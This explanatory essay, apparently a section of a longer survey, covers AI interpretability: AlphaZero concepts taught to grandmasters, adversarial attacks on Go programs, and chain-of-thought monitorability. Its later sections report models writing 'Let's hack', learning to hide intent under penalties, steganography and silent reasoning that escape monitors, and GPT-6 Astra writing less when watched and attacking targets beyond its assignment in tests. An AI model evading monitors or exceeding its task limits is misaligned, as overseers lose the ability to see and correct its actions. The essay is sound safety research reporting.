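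Cammarata also thinks that a neuron's history can explain behaviour that seems odd. A neuron might first respond to the letters "iy", as in "diy", and later in training come to respond to "do it yourself", which does not contain them. The finished neuron would look like a jumble of spelling and meaning to someone who had not seen how one led to the other. He calls this process recursive generalisation, and describes the models as "already clean".

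This argument is only against untranslatable concepts. Cammarata still expects a network that learned by predicting text to divide up the world differently from a person who learned by growing up in it. He thinks people can follow the network's divisions once they stop imposing their own. If he is right, many features that now look alien only need a better description, as the method for adding 36 and 59 did.

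Hyperdimensional cautions that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about his results but wrong about what they imply. Other leading researchers have been less hopeful. Chris Olah of Anthropic, for example, has suggested that a large part of what happens in neural networks may be "effectively unobservable dark matter". Reinterpreting one neuron does not show how many others can be reinterpreted in the same way.

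Researchers can also find order where there is none. Hyperdimensional describes an invented neuron that responds to things including red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles and insulin, all of which Italy produces. But people can find something in common between almost any set of objects if they choose the property after seeing the set. The explanation would become convincing if the neuron responded to Italian tiles and not to Spanish ones. Similarly, a V-shape detector should respond to a half-open book or the neck of a jumper, and much less to a car photographed from the side. Researchers would then have to change the neuron's output and check that later layers lost the information about the shape.

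Cammarata expects AI agents to do much of this work, which would let researchers examine far more neurons than they could by hand. People would then be relying on one system's account of another. An AI's account can be clear and familiar but wrong, as was Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation that it carried the one. The agents' labels would need the same tests on new inputs as labels written by people.

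## What do systems learn when they train without human examples?

Language models learn mostly from human text, so finding human concepts inside them is not surprising. A system that has never seen a human example is a better test of whether those concepts come from the world. The clearest case is AlphaZero, a program from the AI laboratory DeepMind. It started with random weights and the rules of chess, played against itself, and became far stronger than any human player.

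AlphaZero has two parts. A neural network takes a position as input, gives a probability for each possible next move and predicts the result of the game. A search program then uses the network to explore many lines of play before choosing a move. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search favoured and the results of the games, without rewarding it for thinking like a person.

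### The human concepts that AlphaZero found

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) searched for human concepts in every layer of the network and at many points during a million training steps. They trained probes for more than a hundred concepts. Some were as simple as whether a player still has both bishops. Others were scores for qualities such as king safety, taken from Stockfish, a chess program with evaluation rules written by people. They also ran the probes on the raw board and on an untrained network, to check that the network had learned the concepts in training.

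It had. For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about 32,000 steps and then improved quickly. The team also estimated how much different concepts contributed to the network's prediction of the result. In the simplest version, they used only the difference between the two players' numbers of each piece:

prediction ≈ tanh(*w*₁ × pawns + *w*₂ × knights + … + *w*₅ × queens + constant),

where tanh is a function that keeps the total between −1 and 1. After about 128,000 steps, the weights had settled close to the values that beginners learn from books, in which a queen is worth nine pawns and a knight or bishop three. King safety and mobility became important later than the count of pieces did. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the authors, studied games between versions from different stages before he saw these results. He also concluded that AlphaZero had first learned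 what pieces were worth and only later which attacks on a king would succeed.

AlphaZero's openings developed differently from those in human chess, however. It initially gave all 20 possible opening moves about the same probability, then gradually narrowed them to the equivalent of about seven equally likely moves. Recorded human play broadened over time, from the equivalent of little more than one move to between three and four. Results also varied between training runs. In one well-known opening position, two of four runs strongly favored one reply and the other two favored its main alternative. Experts consider the replies about equally good, so the network had little to gain by choosing one over the other.

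The team ran the probes on positions from human games, and the results do not show whether AlphaZero used the information the probes found. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an early version of a later chess study, went further. It pushed the network's activations toward a known strategic concept, which helped the network solve puzzles on that theme.

Two of McGrath and colleagues' results suggest that AlphaZero also learned something other than human concepts. Early in training, its representations increasingly matched Stockfish's measure of threats, but the match weakened as AlphaZero became stronger. The team also broke the activations into components without using human labels, and could not explain most of the components in the later layers.

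### Extracting concepts that players did not have

The later study set out to find such concepts and teach them to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, began with AlphaZero's own search instead of a list of human concepts. In any position, the search prefers one line of play to others. The team recorded the network's activations at each step *t* of the preferred line, *z*⁺ₜ, and of a worse line, *z*⁻ₜ. They then looked for a list of numbers *v*, called a concept vector, such that

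*v* · *z*⁺ₜ > *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step.

The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The vector therefore gives each position a score, which must be higher along the line AlphaZero prefers. The team reversed the inequality for lines AlphaZero might have chosen to avoid something. Many vectors could meet these conditions, so they chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which tends to leave most entries at zero. They also compared the preferred line with several worse ones to make an accidental solution less likely.

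The researchers concentrated on positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, since these were likely to involve ideas AlphaZero had learned late in training. This produced many candidate concepts, but some were already familiar and others applied to only one position.

The first filter tested whether a concept could help another player. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20 per cent of the positions illustrating the concept. The team trained the student on some of these positions and tested it on the rest. Training on a useful concept should have improved the student more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates.

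The second filter tested for novelty. The team ran grandmasters' games and AlphaZero's games through the network and found the main directions in which each set of activations varied. They then tried to rebuild each concept vector from a limited number of these directions:

novelty = error using the human games − error using AlphaZero's games.

They kept a concept only if this difference was positive for every number of directions they used, which removed 27.1 per cent of the concepts left after the first filter. Fewer than 2 in 100 candidates passed both filters.

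A positive score means that AlphaZero's games express the concept better than human games do. Someone may still have had the idea before, and Schut and colleagues accept that a new chess concept may be closely related to several old ones.

### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Four of the world's best players, all current or former world champions, took part. Each first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines of play for the same puzzles, without any name or description of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

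| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players improved from 25 to 47 per cent correct. In one of the first puzzles, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square in the centre. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which tempted the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened the defence around the opponent's king, which justified the apparent waste of time. In one continuation, AlphaZero could then give up its queen for two less valuable pieces and still be better off. The same sacrifice would lose without the pawn's advance. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

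Each part of the plan was familiar to strong players, but the combination went against principles they normally rely on. Schut and colleagues think AlphaZero gives less weight to the value of pieces than people do and switches more readily between the two sides of the board. They also point out that AlphaZero learned to play the best move, while a person may choose one that exploits a tired or hurried opponent.

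The study is small, and the paper calls it a proof of concept. Scores improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. The paper gives this average a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.12. But if each concept counts once, the results vary enough to imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The average gain would then be less than three times its standard error, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

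The study also had no comparison group of grandmasters who practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines. The second set of puzzles may have been easier for some players, or the lesson may just have encouraged them to look for strange moves. The scores could understate what the players learned, because they sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another.

Of the four grades of distance, the concepts that players learned fit the one for concepts that take study, like telling two warblers apart by their song. A short description was not enough to teach them, but a few examples apparently were, given an expert's knowledge of the game. The concepts that players did not learn may have needed more examples or been harder to translate.

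The result cannot show that people could learn everything AlphaZero has learned. The method searched only for concepts that a simple vector could represent, and its first filter removed any that another network could not learn quickly. It was therefore likely to miss the concepts that people would find hardest to learn.

### What Go players learned and what Go programs missed

Go offers a larger but less direct test of whether people can learn from machines. Two players take turns placing stones on a grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. Connected stones form a group, which the opponent captures by filling every empty point next to it. In 2016 AlphaGo, an earlier DeepMind program, beat a leading professional, and players have since used neural networks in their daily training.

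*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) analyses professional games from 1980 to 2026. The researchers used KataGo, a strong open-source program, to predict who would end up controlling each point on the board. They then added a stone at a random empty point and recorded which groups and disputed areas changed together. They repeated this many times to build a network of dependencies, which they summarised in a single number called tension. High tension means one move can affect several fights at once.

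Tension in professional games was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019 and then settled at a higher level than before. This brought professionals' play closer to that of neural network programs, which suggests that professionals have learned to leave more of the board unresolved. But the rise started eight years before AlphaGo's victory, when Go programs were much weaker, so AlphaGo cannot explain all of it. Tension also describes a style of play rather than any particular concept.

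Researchers also found that these programs can misjudge positions that many amateurs can judge correctly. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo's weaknesses. The opponent won 97 per cent of its games against one version of KataGo, even though it loses to human amateurs. Its strategy relied on KataGo misjudging the safety of groups of stones that form a closed ring. One of the researchers learned the strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

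Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added examples of the ring positions to its training. A new attacker still won 56 per cent of games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched heavily before each move.
- The team trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. The defender learned to beat the attacks it had met, but a new attacker won 81 per cent of games after using less than 5 per cent of the defender's computing power. When the defender searched eight times as much, the attacker's success fell to 4 per cent.
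- They also built a program around a different type of network, in case the usual design was to blame. It lost 78 per cent of games to an attacker trained against it.

In the versions tested, these defences make attacks harder but do not eliminate the weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is partly responsible, since a program that plays only copies of itself may never meet certain situations. They found any fixed attack easy to defend against, so training against a much larger and more varied collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program.

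The KataGo case matters for translating a system's concepts into human terms, as well as for robustness. Suppose an overseer had found a pattern in KataGo's activations that tracked whether a group was safe, and had labeled it "safe group". The label would have predicted the program's evaluations well in ordinary games, so those games would not have warned the overseer that the evaluations differ from human judgments of safety when a group forms a ring.

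Davidson would ask whether KataGo has a different concept of safety or is just wrong about ring-shaped groups. In Go, we can tell from the rules that it is wrong, because the group is captured and KataGo loses. Its way of judging safety is a flawed version of ours, even though its play is strong overall. A superhuman system can therefore lack a basic human concept without having a better one in its place.

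### Inventing words for machine concepts

Schut and colleagues found the chess concepts hard to describe. Any description uses existing terms, so it makes a new concept sound like an old one. They suggest that a new concept may need a new name. Been Kim, a co-author, develops this proposal with John Hewitt and Robert Geirhos in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025). They treat understanding AI as a problem of communication between people and machines that have different concepts, and propose inventing words that both can use. A good word would convey precise information but still be general enough to use in many situations.

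To teach a language model such a word, researchers add an entry to its vocabulary and adjust the list of numbers that represents that entry, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained one word to control the length of a model's answers and another to make its answers more varied.

In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), Hewitt and colleagues trained new words for other concepts, including flattery and incorrect answers, and asked the model what the words meant. To check an explanation, they put it into the model's instructions in place of the new word and measured whether it had the same effect. Sometimes an ordinary word could replace the new one even though people would see no connection between them.

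This check is valuable because it does not depend on whether an explanation sounds plausible. But the words in these experiments mostly stood for concepts people already had. The results show that a new word can control a model. Showing that a person can learn an unfamiliar concept from it would be harder. A name alone could also let people refer to a concept they still did not understand, like Cappelen and Dever's "gloobish". The grandmasters' experience suggests that learners would need examples and a way to test themselves, and that the name would mainly help them discuss what they had learned.

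### Will AI learning move away from human data?

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, expect more systems to learn as AlphaZero did. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that imitating people can make a system competent at many things but cannot take it beyond what people already understand. They also think the most useful human data is running out. In their view, future systems will learn mainly by acting in the world over long periods and observing the results. The systems' rewards would come from measurements, such as a student's exam results or a patient's heart rate, instead of a person's opinion of each action.

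Silver and Sutton also expect such systems to develop non-human ways of reasoning. A system trained only on human thought from three centuries ago might have reasoned about physics in Newton's terms, and would have needed to experiment to get beyond them. They acknowledge that moving away from human data could make systems harder to interpret.

This is a forecast. Current language models already have human concepts from pretraining when they start learning from rewards. The later training could build on those concepts or gradually replace some of them. We can't learn which from AlphaZero, because it started without human concepts.

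Chess is also unusually well suited to learning without people. The rules never change, every game ends with a clear result, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. Formal mathematics shares some of these advantages, since software can check a proof. But a school testing whether a new way of teaching improved its pupils' lives might have to wait decades, and people would still disagree about what counted as an improvement.

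A larger world could make a system's concepts either more or less like ours. Chess may exaggerate the similarity, because people invented the game and chose its goal, and the program starts with the same pieces and squares as a human player. A system that studied proteins or financial markets could divide up its subject in many more ways. But a small world gives a system little reason to learn concepts that its one task does not require. According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, a system with many tasks in a rich environment should have more reason to learn the concepts that people use.

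The concepts were also easier to teach because chess is so limited. The grandmasters could follow AlphaZero's moves, look for better replies and see why White was winning. But if a system recommended an economic policy for reasons nobody had considered, people could not check it by playing out the next ten years several times.

Research on scientific discovery provides some evidence from a field with no fixed rules or final score. *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021) describes a method that looks for plausible hypotheses that scientists are unlikely to think of, such as a useful property of a chemical compound that few experts on that property have studied. A setting called *β* determines how much weight the method gives to avoiding what scientists would think of. When *β* is 0, the method considers only plausibility. As *β* increases, the suggestions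 move further from what experts usually study, but they remain plausible until *β* is very high.

Artiles and colleagues used a similar approach to search for unlikely research directions, and human experts could follow the results. A company that sells tools for finding research ideas funded the work, and two of the authors co-founded that company, so an independent replication would be useful.

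*The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) calls this kind of system a "cultural alien". Its ideas are unfamiliar because of how scientists divide themselves into fields and train their students, but scientists can still understand them. A "cognitive alien" would make predictions that no human scientist could understand. The chess concepts that grandmasters learned from AlphaZero were also unfamiliar partly because of how people teach the game, but AlphaZero learned from its own games, while the scientific systems learned from human papers. Training without human examples is therefore not necessary for a system's ideas to seem strange, and it does not prevent people from learning some of them.

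## Will AI systems keep reasoning in human language?

AlphaZero never puts its reasoning into words, so people have to work out its ideas from its moves or its activations. Today's leading language models write out much of their reasoning before they answer, and developers rely on reading this text, called the chain of thought. Whether models will keep writing it is a separate question from whether they will develop alien concepts. A model can reason silently with ordinary concepts, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with "spider", and it could write fluent English while giving some words meanings of its own. If written reasoning disappeared, people would lose their easiest way of finding out what a model was thinking, even if its concepts did not change.

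### Why models write their reasoning down

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, networks that send each token through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves up the stack, and later tokens can draw on what the lower layers computed for earlier ones. What a high layer computes can return to a low layer only through the token produced at the top of the stack, which is added to the input and enters again at the bottom. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, concludes that any long enough series of dependent steps must therefore pass through the text the model writes.

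Suppose a puzzle has 300 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, and a network with 100 layers can do at most one step per layer. It cannot finish the puzzle silently, because a single pass through the layers allows only 100 steps. If it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back, it gets another 100. By writing *n* tokens, a network with *L* layers can do up to about

*n* × *L*

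steps in sequence. The text therefore serves as working memory.

Even if a model has to write out its reasoning, people may not be able to read it, because the model could in principle give every token a private meaning. Korbak and colleagues think current models use words much as people do because pretraining has thoroughly taught them human usage. Their "externalised reasoning property" combines the claims that a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory on sufficiently difficult tasks and that people can understand this chain of thought by default.

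Models also tend to write out reasoning that they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity from necessity, which applies when a task is too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. An observer can rely on necessity for as long as it lasts, but a model that learned to hide something could stop writing out reasoning it could do silently. Nobody knows how much of the success of monitoring so far depends on each.

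### What observers can learn from the text

A chain-of-thought monitor is usually another AI model that reads the reasoning and flags suspicious passages, so that a person can review them or software can block the action. Models are often surprisingly open in their reasoning. Korbak and colleagues quote models that wrote "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", and one that said it was transferring money because a website had told it to. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading the reasoning can be far more effective than watching only what a model does and says.

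According to Pachocki, a model might reveal in its reasoning what it would leave out of its answer, because it has no direct incentive to make the reasoning look innocent if developers reward only the outcome. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, it hid the chain of thought from users, mainly to avoid pressure to clean up the reasoning, and secondarily to stop competitors from training their own models on it.

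In *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI reported that penalising a model during training for "bad thoughts" in its reasoning left most of the misbehaviour in place and taught the model to hide its intent.

Training can also affect the reasoning indirectly. Largely the same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to write pleasing answers may start to write pleasing reasoning too. Korbak and colleagues also describe a slower effect. If developers use a monitor to find and fix training tasks on which models cheat, the cheating that survives into later training runs will tend to be the kind the monitor missed. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally graded several models' reasoning during training. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

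Even if developers never alter the chain of thought, it leaves out some of the model's reasoning. Some harmful acts take little thought, and a model working on a hard task might write down only the innocent part of its reasoning. A chain of thought with no harmful reasoning in it is therefore strong evidence of safety only if the model could not have done that reasoning without writing it down. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) recommends testing models' dangerous capabilities without a chain of thought. Developers would need to show that a model could not cause a catastrophe through reasoning in a single forward pass.

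### How the language can drift

Reinforcement learning rewards reasoning that leads to the right result, whether or not anyone can follow it. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first showing it worked examples, and the model switched between languages in the middle of its reasoning. For its successor, R1, DeepSeek began with cleaned-up examples and added a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek reported that this reward slightly reduced performance.

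A reader who knew both languages could follow much of R1-Zero's mixed text, so the mixing alone is not evidence of alien concepts. The remedy, a reward for consistent language, acts directly on the chain of thought. It is much milder than a penalty for bad thoughts, but Korbak and colleagues warn that training a model to reason in a particular style could also make the text a less faithful record of its reasoning.

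Changes in what words mean are harder to notice. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that OpenAI models repeatedly used words such as "vantage", "disclaim" and "craft" in their reasoning where the dictionary meanings made little sense. Such a word might be shorthand for a familiar idea, for example an advantage or a refusal. It might also be a verbal habit with no effect on the answer, or it might stand for a distinction that English has no word for.

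A strange word in a transcript is, by itself, weak evidence of an alien concept. Researchers could investigate the word in much the same way as an unlabelled feature in the activations. They could delete or replace it to see whether the model's answer changes, then test whether a proposed meaning predicts where the word appears in new reasoning.

A model could also hide a message in text that reads normally, which researchers call steganography. For example, it could choose between "but" and "however" to record a yes or a no. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, the model it released in September 2026, OpenAI reported that it had seen no evidence of reasoning hidden this way. It inferred that the risk of Astra evading a monitor may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning.

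### Reasoning without text

Written tokens are a narrow channel. If a model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, one token can carry at most

log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits.

A list of 4,096 activations, each stored in 16 bits, could carry up to 65,536 bits, nearly 4,000 times as much as a single token. A network would not use all of that capacity, but the difference explains why developers might want a model to pass activations forward instead of words. This is called latent reasoning, and people who worry about it often call the result "neuralese".

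Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues published in 2024, shows the idea in a simple form. Normally, a model uses the activations *h* in its final layer to choose a token. It then looks up the list of numbers *E* that represents that token and uses the list as its next input:

next input = *E*(chosen token).

Coconut omits the choice of a token and feeds the activations straight back:

next input = *h*.

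The model repeats this for several steps and then returns to writing text. During training, Hao and colleagues gradually replaced written reasoning steps with these unwritten ones. A monitor that reads text would see the question and the answer but not the steps between them.

Recurrent depth, which Geiping and colleagues explored in 2025, changes what happens before each token. The network sends its activations through some of its layers repeatedly. Suppose a network has 20 layers at the start, a block of 60 in the middle and 20 at the end. If it runs the middle block *r* times, its depth for each token is

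20 + 60*r* + 20.

One run gives the ordinary depth of 100, two runs give 160, and five give 340, which is enough for the network to complete the 300-step puzzle without writing anything. The extra runs use the same weights, so the network gains depth without becoming larger. It can still write a chain of thought, but fewer problems require one.

Both methods move reasoning out of the text that a monitor can check, but neither requires new concepts. The looped layers might work through ordinary intermediate steps, as Claude Opus 4.5's layers did in arithmetic. Tools that read activations might recover such steps, though their errors and omissions would then matter much more. Latent reasoning does remove one pressure towards human concepts, because the model no longer has to put every intermediate result into words and can carry forward results that no existing word fits.

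### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

In *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, the journalist Shakeel Hashim (2026) traces the alarm about Astra to a report in the technology publication The Information. An anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development told the publication that the model uses recurrent depth. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher at Redwood Research, said that the news, if true, "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

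Pachocki replied that OpenAI cares deeply about chain-of-thought monitoring and that the depth of Astra's computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He did not deny that Astra uses recurrence, and OpenAI gave Hashim no further detail. OpenAI has since referred to architectural changes in Astra, but accounts as late as December 2026 still describe the looping only as reported.

If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra is a long way from a model that does all its reasoning silently. In the puzzle example, twice the original depth would allow 200 of the 300 steps, so the network would still have to write something down. But depth sets only an upper limit on silent reasoning, and a better-trained network can do more with the same number of layers. Some of Astra's critics object more to the precedent than to the amount of silent reasoning. They want a norm that no company weakens monitorability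 to improve performance, and in their view any use of recurrence would break it.

OpenAI's own tests provide firmer evidence that Astra is harder to monitor. According to The Stack, a technology news site, OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehaviour. The chains of thought are shorter, more of them are empty or nearly empty, and they often leave out information a monitor would need. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* adds that Astra sometimes wrote much less when the testers told it that a monitor was reading. In some successful simulated attacks, it used its tools without writing any reasoning, even at the highest reasoning settings. It became even harder to monitor when the testers told it to evade the monitor.

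OpenAI stresses that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many serious misalignment flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Better behaviour would explain this, and OpenAI's other alignment tests support that explanation. But if the flagging process relied partly on written reasoning, a model that wrote less would also receive fewer flags. The two explanations are hard to separate without a check that does not depend on the written reasoning.

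Astra's reasoning can still be informative. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) placed it in simulated computer networks and tested whether it would attack targets outside its assignment. According to Financial Express, Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra often recognised the limits of the task in its reasoning and then went beyond them, so a monitor reading that reasoning would have seen in plain English that the model knew those limits.

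OpenAI said it was confident that the architectural changes had not caused the drop in monitorability, and linked the drop instead to Astra's greater ability to do tasks without verbalising them. If ordinary improvements in capability reduce monitorability by themselves, avoiding looped networks will not be enough to preserve it.

### OpenAI's study of what weakens monitoring

OpenAI examined the causes in a study of its models from GPT-5 to Astra, published on 10 November 2026 by a team whose senior members include Pachocki. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) measured two things that should affect how well a monitor can work: how much a model can do without a chain of thought, and its controllability, which is its ability to change its written reasoning on request. These correspond roughly to the two reasons Korbak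 and colleagues gave for models to think out loud. A model that can do more without writing has less need to write, and a model with more control over its writing could more easily override its habits.

The team found that ability without a chain of thought improves as the base model, the network that comes out of pretraining, gets better at predicting text. The usual measure of this is perplexity. For a text of *N* tokens,

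log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × the sum of log *P*(each token, given the tokens before it),

so a lower value means that the model gave higher probabilities to the tokens that actually came next.

The connection makes sense because people leave out many reasoning steps when they write. A textbook may state a problem and then print "so *x* = 7" without showing the steps. To predict the 7, a model has to do those steps in its activations. Pretraining therefore rewards silent reasoning wherever an author skipped steps. The LessWrong user draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, gathers more evidence of the link and asks every leading laboratory to publish the figures for its own models. The most useful figure would be the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete without writing any reasoning.

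Wang and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve silent reasoning, which makes the early worries about recurrent depth look more reasonable. The finding is compatible with OpenAI's statement that architecture did not cause the drop in Astra, since a change could improve silent reasoning in general without explaining much of the drop in that model.

The findings on controllability are more surprising, because they partly reverse what OpenAI had reported eight months earlier. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduced CoT-Control, a set of tests that give a model a problem and a rule for its reasoning, such as not using the word "chromosome" while working through a genetics question. The score is the percentage of chains of thought that obey the rule.

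The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a study in which most models scored below 10 per cent on controlling their reasoning, although they could control their final answers in 38 to 69 per cent of cases. GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", but it used the word, identified the mistake, and then wrote it four more times. The study also found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers reduced controllability by more than a factor of ten.

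By September the scores had changed a great deal. For chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Financial Express gives these figures from OpenAI's tests:

| Model | Chains of thought that followed the rule |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

The range of lengths matters because control is harder to maintain over a long chain. In March, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 0.3 per cent on chains of 10,000 characters. That length is probably well over 1,250 tokens, so the score is not directly comparable with those in the table. The rise within the table is still very large.

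Wang and colleagues report that reinforcement learning and model-generated data can both increase controllability, so the March result on reinforcement learning may have been specific to the models or tasks studied. Pachocki suggests one possible reason for the difference in his essay. Newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. A model that learns to follow instructions about its messages may learn to follow them in its reasoning too. Data written by other models could have a similar effect if it contains chains of thought, because the model would learn to produce reasoning as just another style of text.

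The team calls both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. Controllability shows that a model can change its reasoning, not that it intends to deceive anyone. According to Inc. Russia, a business magazine, models with more control were no better at evading monitors in some tests. That is plausible because a model can change its wording without hiding its argument. If it replaces "chromosome" with "the structure that carries the genes", a monitor will still follow the reasoning. To hide a plan that it has to work out in writing, the model would need to disguise every step without losing track of the plan. If it can do the task silently, it needs hardly any control over its wording, since it can write nothing.

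Wang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their chains of thought. The next release fits this forecast, since the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra evades chain-of-thought monitoring better than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. He expects that such monitoring will soon have little value where it matters most, though he accepts that monitors that see both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

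### When agents write for one another

Much of the text AI systems now produce is for other AI systems. For example, several agents may divide up a programming task and exchange messages about their progress. If developers reward the group for finishing, the messages only have to make sense to the agents.

Korbak and colleagues cite 2020 experiments by Lazaridou and colleagues as an early sign of where this can lead. One agent described a picture and another had to pick it out from several. Rewarding the pair for correct choices can change how they use language. Suppose the speaker starts to say "dog" for any picture with a dark background, and the listener learns to choose such pictures. The pair will do well, and every message will be an English word, but a person reading the messages will think they are about dogs. A dark background is a familiar concept, but a reader could discover the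 new meaning only by comparing the messages with the pictures.

The same problem could defeat a monitor that reads one agent at a time, because a message's meaning may depend on what the agents have come to expect from one another. Agents might also exchange activations instead of text. This would be easiest between copies of one model, but the success of vec2vec suggests that different models could learn to translate each other's activations.

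However, an agent that has to work with unfamiliar models, human colleagues and ordinary software needs a language they all share, and English or program code is the obvious choice. Private conventions are most likely among agents that train together for a long time and rarely deal with outsiders. Developers can therefore discourage such conventions by varying an agent's training partners and including people among them.

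Messages between agents also complicate the rule against supervising reasoning. Developers have good reasons to train an agent's messages, since a rude or misleading message can do harm. For instance, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes separate tests for unintended communication between agents. But if an agent does part of its reasoning in its messages, training the messages also trains that reasoning.

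### What it would cost to keep reasoning readable

Developers can make some choices that favour readable reasoning. Korbak and colleagues ask them to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability falls during training, for example, a developer could go back to an earlier version. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that under the EU's code of practice, the reporting that Korbak and colleagues request becomes a filing to the AI Office. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of Korbak's co-authors, so he had asked developers to report the same change that his company later found in Astra.

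Korbak and colleagues accept that training the chain of thought directly might sometimes make a model much safer, and that a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in return. They also decline to recommend showing the reasoning to users. More people could then spot problems, but companies would be under pressure to train away anything embarrassing.

It may be possible to improve readability through training without teaching a model to hide. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. If *q* is the request, *c* the chain of thought and *y* the output, they aim to increase the mutual information, which is the average of

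log [*P*(*y* | *q*, *c*) / *P*(*y* | *q*)].

Suppose a model that screens loan applications is equally likely to approve or reject one when its reasoning is not taken into account. If its reasoning raises the probability of rejection to 0.9 and it then rejects the application, the reasoning provides log₂(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.85 bits of information about the decision. If the reasoning fits either decision equally well, it provides zero bits.

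The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model has none to learn to fool. Bakker and Anwar tested it on models whose reasoning had deliberately been made harder to monitor in one of three ways: training to compress it, training against a monitor, or training on synthetic documents. Monitorability improved in all three cases. But the formula doesn't require the text to be readable. A private code could predict the output just as well as English, so developers would still have to check that people and monitors understood what the model wrote. The results also don't show whether the method would work on a model that was trying to evade oversight.

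Another proposal, from the *Concrete Roadmap*, is to let the reasoning drift and train a second model to translate it. This would preserve some of the performance gained from drift, but someone would have to verify the translations. Pachocki hopes to combine reading the reasoning with monitors that have direct access to a network's activations. OpenAI already uses several layers of monitoring. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes check the activations for patterns, and other models then review the reasoning and tool use.

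The most direct way to keep reasoning in text is to use a smaller model that has to write more. Inc. Russia reports that OpenAI's earlier research found that such a model, given a long chain of thought, can sometimes match a stronger one that writes little. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. Suppose it uses one unit of computing power per token and needs 10,000 tokens for a task, while the larger model uses three units per token and needs 1,000. The smaller model would use 10,000 units instead of 3,000, and the user would probably wait longer for the answer. The difference would add up for a company that handles millions of requests a day, and its customers would notice it if a competitor chose the design that needs less computing power.

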